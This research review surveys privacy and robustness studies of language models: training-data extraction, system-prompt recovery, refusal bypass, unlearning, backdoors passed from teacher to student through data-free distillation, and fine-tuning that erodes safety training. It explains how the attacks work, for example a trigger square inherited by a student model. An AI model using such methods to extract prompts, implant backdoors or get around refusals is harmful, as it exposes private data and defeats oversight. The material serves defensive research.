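Many models have already learned from private text without such protection. *LLM-PBE* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit for measuring how much of that text an outsider can recover. Hong shares first authorship with Qinbin Li and Chulin Xie. The toolkit includes attacks that extract training data, infer whether a text was in the training data, recover hidden system prompts and get around a model's refusals. Its data include the Enron emails, cases from the European Court of Human Rights, computer code and more than 6,000 prompts written for ChatGPT. Li, Hong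 and colleagues tested Pythia, Llama 2, Vicuna, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several versions of Claude, but they did not run every attack on every model.

Larger models leaked more training data. The Pythia models allow a fair comparison because they come in many sizes but were all trained on the same data in the same order. The larger ones completed more of the Enron email addresses correctly. They almost never correctly completed invented addresses in the same format, so they were recalling the real ones rather than guessing.

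Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, made those data much easier to extract. Llama 2 7B correctly supplied 0.8 per cent of the missing names and 2.6 per cent of the locations before it was fine-tuned on the court cases, and 10.4 and 19.2 per cent afterwards. After fine-tuning, details at the start of a passage were the hardest to extract, although the paper's introduction includes a warning to developers about these details in particular.

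Li and colleagues compared two defences for the fine-tuning data. Scrubbing removes names and other identifying details from the text before training. Differentially private training limits how much each example can affect the gradient, then adds noise. With ε = 8, differentially private training reduced extractions from 24.2 to 3.2 per cent and one membership attack's score from 97.9 to 50.9 per cent, while the model's perplexity on new text rose only from 7.53 to 8.02. Scrubbing reduced extractions to 4.0 per cent, but perplexity nearly doubled to 14.01, and the same membership attack still scored 87 per cent.

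Neither defence protects what people write in prompts. Li's group recovered about 81 per cent of GPT-4's system prompts almost exactly by using the best of several simple attacks on each prompt. Adding an instruction to keep the prompt secret lowered this to 79 per cent at best. Models can also infer personal details that a writer didn't state. Given invented online comments, Claude 2.1 correctly inferred 35 per cent of the writers' attributes, such as age or occupation, within three tries, and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred 87 per cent. Protecting the training data would not prevent this, because the model infers the attributes from the comments themselves.

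Fine-tuning can also expose data from a model's original training. In *Shake to Leak* (2024), a team led by Zhangheng Li that included Hong found this in diffusion models, which generate images. In the worst case, fine-tuning raised the score of a membership attack by 5.4 points. The number of private images an attacker could extract rose from almost none to an average of 15.8 per targeted category. A company that releases a model for others to fine-tune therefore cannot rely only on privacy tests of the original model.

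### Whether quantization reduces leakage

One might expect rounding a model's weights to make its memory of the training data less exact. In *How Quantization Impacts Privacy Risk on LLMs for Code?*, a study Hong was not involved in, Haque, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that complete code. They ran four membership attacks on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, using 1,000 pieces of text from the training data and 1,000 from outside it.

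At 8 bits, the attacks were almost as successful as before, with scores falling by at most about 0.2 per cent (for example, from 63.95 to 63.82). Haque and colleagues call the reduction significant, which is true statistically, but it would make no practical difference to anyone whose code was in the training data. At 4 bits, the largest fall was 10 per cent, from 67.1 to 60.4, but most were much smaller. The smallest model also became noticeably worse at completing code.

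Eight-bit quantization seems to preserve a model's privacy risks along with most of its other behaviour. Four-bit quantization sometimes reduces those risks, but it does not replace a defence designed to protect privacy. The models tested are small and old, so larger models may behave differently, and the study did not measure how much text an attacker could extract.

### Removing knowledge after training

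When a model has memorized something it should not reveal, retraining it from scratch is usually too expensive. Unlearning is further training meant to remove the unwanted knowledge. The basic method, gradient ascent, makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text but often damages its other knowledge. Developers usually limit the damage by also training on a large sample of text that the model should retain.

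Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, with Hong as third author, try to reduce the need for this extra text. Their method adjusts the training for each token according to p, the probability that the model currently gives it. The weight on each token is:

w = β · σ(β · log(p / (1 − p)))

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. When β is 1, the weight equals p, so a token with a probability of 0.9 gets nine times the weight of one with a probability of 0.1. Training therefore focuses on tokens the model still gives a high probability and puts less weight on those that have become unlikely. Unlike some earlier methods, CALIBURN doesn't need a frozen copy of the original model, which takes extra memory and becomes less useful for comparison as the model changes.

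In an example about the Harry Potter books, CALIBURN sharply lowered the probability of words tied to the subject, such as "magical", while an earlier method spread its effect across the whole answer. Yang and colleagues report that CALIBURN balances forgetting and general ability better than earlier methods on MUSE, a benchmark that covers books and news, and WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge.

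Unlike differential privacy, CALIBURN gives no mathematical limit on what remains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* warns that a removed fact may still be inferred from related facts the model retains. For instance, a model that no longer states where someone works may still name their colleagues and their office's street. To check whether the private fact is gone, a developer has to test for these indirect routes as well as for the original text.

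## What later training passes on, preserves or damages

Distillation also compresses a model, by training a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". A developer may also train a finished model further to adapt it to a new task or update it. Either kind of training can pass on hidden behaviour or weaken a model's safety, just as quantization sometimes weakens refusals.

### Backdoors in distilled models

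A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. Suppose an attacker publishes an image classifier that works normally, except that it labels any picture with a small white square in the corner "aeroplane". A developer who distils this model shows it many pictures x and trains the student to reduce:

loss = Σ KL(T(x) ‖ S(x))

Here T(x) and S(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much these probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. If the pictures are ordinary photographs without the square, the student has little chance to learn the backdoor.

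Often the developer doesn't have the teacher's training photographs, perhaps because they are private. In data-free distillation, the developer uses artificial or unrelated pictures instead. The developer can make an artificial picture by starting with random noise and adjusting it until the teacher confidently gives the wanted label. If that label is "aeroplane", the easiest adjustment may be to add a white square, which triggers the teacher's backdoor. The student would then learn the backdoor even though the attacker never touched the student's training data.

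*Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023), co-written by Hong, deals with the risk that a student model inherits a backdoor from its teacher. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss the backdoor, because the student behaves normally until the trigger appears. A defence has to keep trigger-like pictures out of the distillation, or find and remove what the student learned from them. *Trap and Replace* (2022), also co-written by Hong, confines a backdoor to a part of the network that is easy to replace.

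### Making a watermark or a refusal last

A model's owner can also use a backdoor as a watermark to prove that someone has copied the model. The owner trains the model to give a secret label to pictures with a secret trigger, then tests the suspected copy on those pictures. With ten possible labels, an unrelated model would give the secret label about 10 per cent of the time, so a much higher rate is evidence of copying.

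The watermark has to survive if the copier fine-tunes or prunes the model. *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image* (2024), also co-written by Hong, aims to create a watermark that does, using one image unlike the model's training data ("OoD" stands for "out of distribution"). This kind of watermark works the same way as a malicious backdoor, so techniques that make it hard to remove could also help an attacker make a backdoor hard to remove.

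Developers also want a model's refusals to survive fine-tuning. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning can undo safety training even when the new examples are harmless. *LoX* (2025), which Hong co-wrote, tries to prevent this through low-rank extrapolation. This method moves a weight matrix further in a few of the directions in which safety training changed it. For example, if safety training raised a weight from 0.30 to 0.40, extrapolation might take it to 0.45. If fine-tuning then lowers the weight by 0.08, it ends at 0.37 instead of 0.32 and keeps more of the increase from safety training.

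Another approach is to put the safeguard outside the model. An agent is a system in which a language model takes actions, such as opening a patient's records. *GuardAgent* (2025), to which Hong contributed, uses a second agent to check the first one's actions. This protection does not depend on whether the first model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning or quantization. But the guard also relies on a language model, so a developer who compresses the guard has to test it again.

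### Training models on junk posts

An attacker who controls as little as 0.1 per cent of a model's training text can implant behaviour that lasts through later training. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* whether ordinary social media posts, not written as an attack, can also do lasting harm. Shuo Xing and Hong are equal lead authors. Zhangyang Wang had the original idea. Hong designed the experiments with Xing, analysed most of the results and wrote the manuscript.

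The team used continual pre-training, in which a finished model keeps learning to predict the next token of raw text. They took posts from Twitter, now X, and defined junk in two ways. The first was based on engagement. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The second was based on content. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, separated sensational or superficial posts from informative ones, and its labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76 per cent of the time.

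Each training set had about 1.2 million tokens, and the team trained the models on it for three passes. They then trained every model on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers, because training on raw text makes a chat model worse at following instructions. They also trained the original models on these examples before making comparisons.

The main reasoning test was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, with a prompt telling the model to think step by step. (One table in the paper describes ARC as a test of visual puzzles, but that is a different benchmark with the same initials.) These are the percentages of correct answers under the engagement definition.

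| Model | No extra posts | Control posts | Junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 |

All four models did worse after training on junk posts than after training on control posts, but the gap was 15 points for Llama and 4 to 7 for the others. Llama also lost much of its ability to find information in long texts. On a task that involves tracking the values of variables, it scored 86.3 after training on control posts and 22.4 after training on junk.

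The personality results come mostly from Llama. Its psychopathy score on a multiple-choice questionnaire rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on junk, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on control posts. In the two larger Qwen models, the score never exceeded 3 after either kind of training. These scores measure which answers a model picks and are weak evidence of how it would treat people.

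Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 70B on junk. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 57.8 to 52.7 per cent, so a larger model can get worse too. However, they did not train a control version, so some of that loss may come from continual pre-training itself rather than the junk.

### How much of the damage comes from junk

Training on control posts also reduced safety. Xing's team gave the models harmful instructions from AdvBench and had GPT-4o rate how dangerous the replies were. When junk was defined by content, Llama's risk score rose from 61.4 to 83.8 after training only on the informative control posts, and to 84.4 after training only on junk. Almost all of the increase therefore came from the training itself rather than the junk content.

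For the engagement definition, the revised paper adds comparisons with C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and with randomly chosen posts. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Higher scores are better for reasoning and long texts, but worse for risk.

| Extra training text | Reasoning | Long texts | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular posts (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
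| Cleaned web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on cleaned web pages lowered reasoning scores by 10.6 points, just over half of the 20 points lost with junk, and raised risk about half as much as junk did. Junk clearly did more damage, but its effect on reasoning looks larger when it is compared only with the long posts than when it is compared with ordinary web text.

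The loss on long texts is different. Training on cleaned web pages hardly caused it, while training on random posts caused about three quarters as much as training on junk. Half the posts in the collection have 30 tokens or fewer, so a model may lose its skill with long texts simply by training on very short ones.

Popularity seems to matter more than length for reasoning. When the team selected posts by popularity alone, accuracy was 54.1 per cent after training on popular posts and 70.7 per cent after training on posts with no engagement. Selecting by length alone gave a smaller gap of 10 points. Nobody has yet shown which feature of popular posts harms reasoning. The junk posts were angrier and more negative than the control posts and referred more often to the writer, but Xing and colleagues treat these differences only as possible explanations. Repetition is an unlikely cause, because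 the control set contained more duplicates.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had a larger effect than the choice of text. At ten times the usual rate, Llama scored 40.3 on long texts after training on control posts, below the 71.0 it scored after training on junk at the usual rate. At a tenth of the usual rate, it scored 87.6 even after junk. Junk was worse than control posts at all three rates. A developer could avoid much of the damage by lowering the learning rate, but the model would learn less from the new text.

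Mixing in better text also reduced the damage. Under the content definition, reasoning accuracy was the same with 80 per cent junk as with 20 per cent (77.6), and only pure junk lowered it. Under the engagement definition, accuracy fell with each increase in junk, from 72.1 with none to 71.2 at 20 per cent, 69.3 at 50, 64.1 at 80 and 57.2 at 100. A developer who adds a small share of viral posts to a varied collection should therefore expect a much smaller effect than the headline result.

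### Skipped reasoning and incomplete recovery

After junk training, Llama often skipped some or all of its reasoning before answering, which Xing and colleagues call thought-skipping. Sometimes it wrote no reasoning, sometimes it began without a plan, and sometimes it planned two steps, such as listing the candidates and then comparing their weights, but answered after the first.

GPT-4o-mini sorted Llama's wrong answers by type. After training on short, popular posts, Llama got 501 questions wrong, and about 75 per cent of those answers had no reasoning. After training on posts chosen only for being short, it got 402 wrong, and about 30 per cent of those answers had no reasoning. Short text alone therefore does not explain why Llama skipped reasoning so often. But Llama might have got the same questions wrong even with reasoning, so these counts don't prove that skipping it caused the errors.

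The team tested this by asking Llama to revise its answers. When Llama criticized its own work, it wrote more reasoning but made more mistakes, so restoring the format was not enough. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the criticism, the errors fell, and after six rounds thought-skipping was about as rare as in the original model. But GPT-4o-mini's criticism also corrected facts and logic, so the improvement does not show that Llama had kept its own ability to reason.

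Further training repaired only part of the damage. The team increased the instruction training from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, and the larger set contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. More training on control posts helped less. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the original on reasoning and 9 points below it on long texts, and their AdvBench risk was 17.4 points higher.

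These gaps overstate how much of the harm from junk remained, because the original model had no continual pre-training. A fairer test would compare the repaired model with a control model given the same repair. The team also used only one instruction set and at most 1.2 million tokens of control posts. The damage remained after these repairs, but a longer or better one might remove it.

### The revision and the press coverage

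The paper first appeared in October 2025, and its project page, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025), still shows the original figures. A later revision changed the control set for the engagement definition and recalculated the scores. Llama's reasoning accuracy after training on control posts fell from 74.9 to 72.1, which narrowed the gap with junk from 17.7 to 14.9 points. Its AdvBench risk after training on control posts fell from 77.6 to 68.0, which widened the gap on safety. The results for pure junk did not change. The revision's text still gives the control model's AdvBench risk as 77.6, while its main table gives 68.0.

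The new title adds "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X", and the conclusions are more cautious. The project page calls data quality "a causal driver of LLM capability decay". In the revised abstract, the "social effects of data could be a causal driver", and the paper leaves open whether data from other platforms would have the same effect. The training text did cause the difference in scores, since the models differed only in that text. But it is still uncertain which property of the text was responsible, and the added comparisons make popularity a less complete explanation than it seemed in 2025.

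Hong's public summary made a stronger claim than the revised paper. *AI like ChatGPT can get “brain rot” by scrolling the internet*, a news article from the time, quotes a post in which Hong described "a clear dose-response effect". This fits Llama's reasoning scores under the engagement definition, but not those under the content definition. It also does not fit Llama's AdvBench risk, which jumped from 68.6 to 89.0 when the share of junk rose from 20 to 50 per cent and then stayed about level.

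VICE's *Constant Scrolling Is Giving AI Brain Rot* went further, describing the damage as permanent and the team as led by Hong. Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2025) Fortune article, *Just like humans, AI can get ‘brain rot’ from low-quality text*, was more careful and noted that the study had not been peer-reviewed. It also reported that junk made the models less agreeable, which is true under the engagement definition, but under the content definition all four models scored as more agreeable after junk than after control posts. The Decoder's *Junk data from X makes large language models lose reasoning skills* dated the posts to 2010, while the revised paper dates them to between 2021 and 2023.
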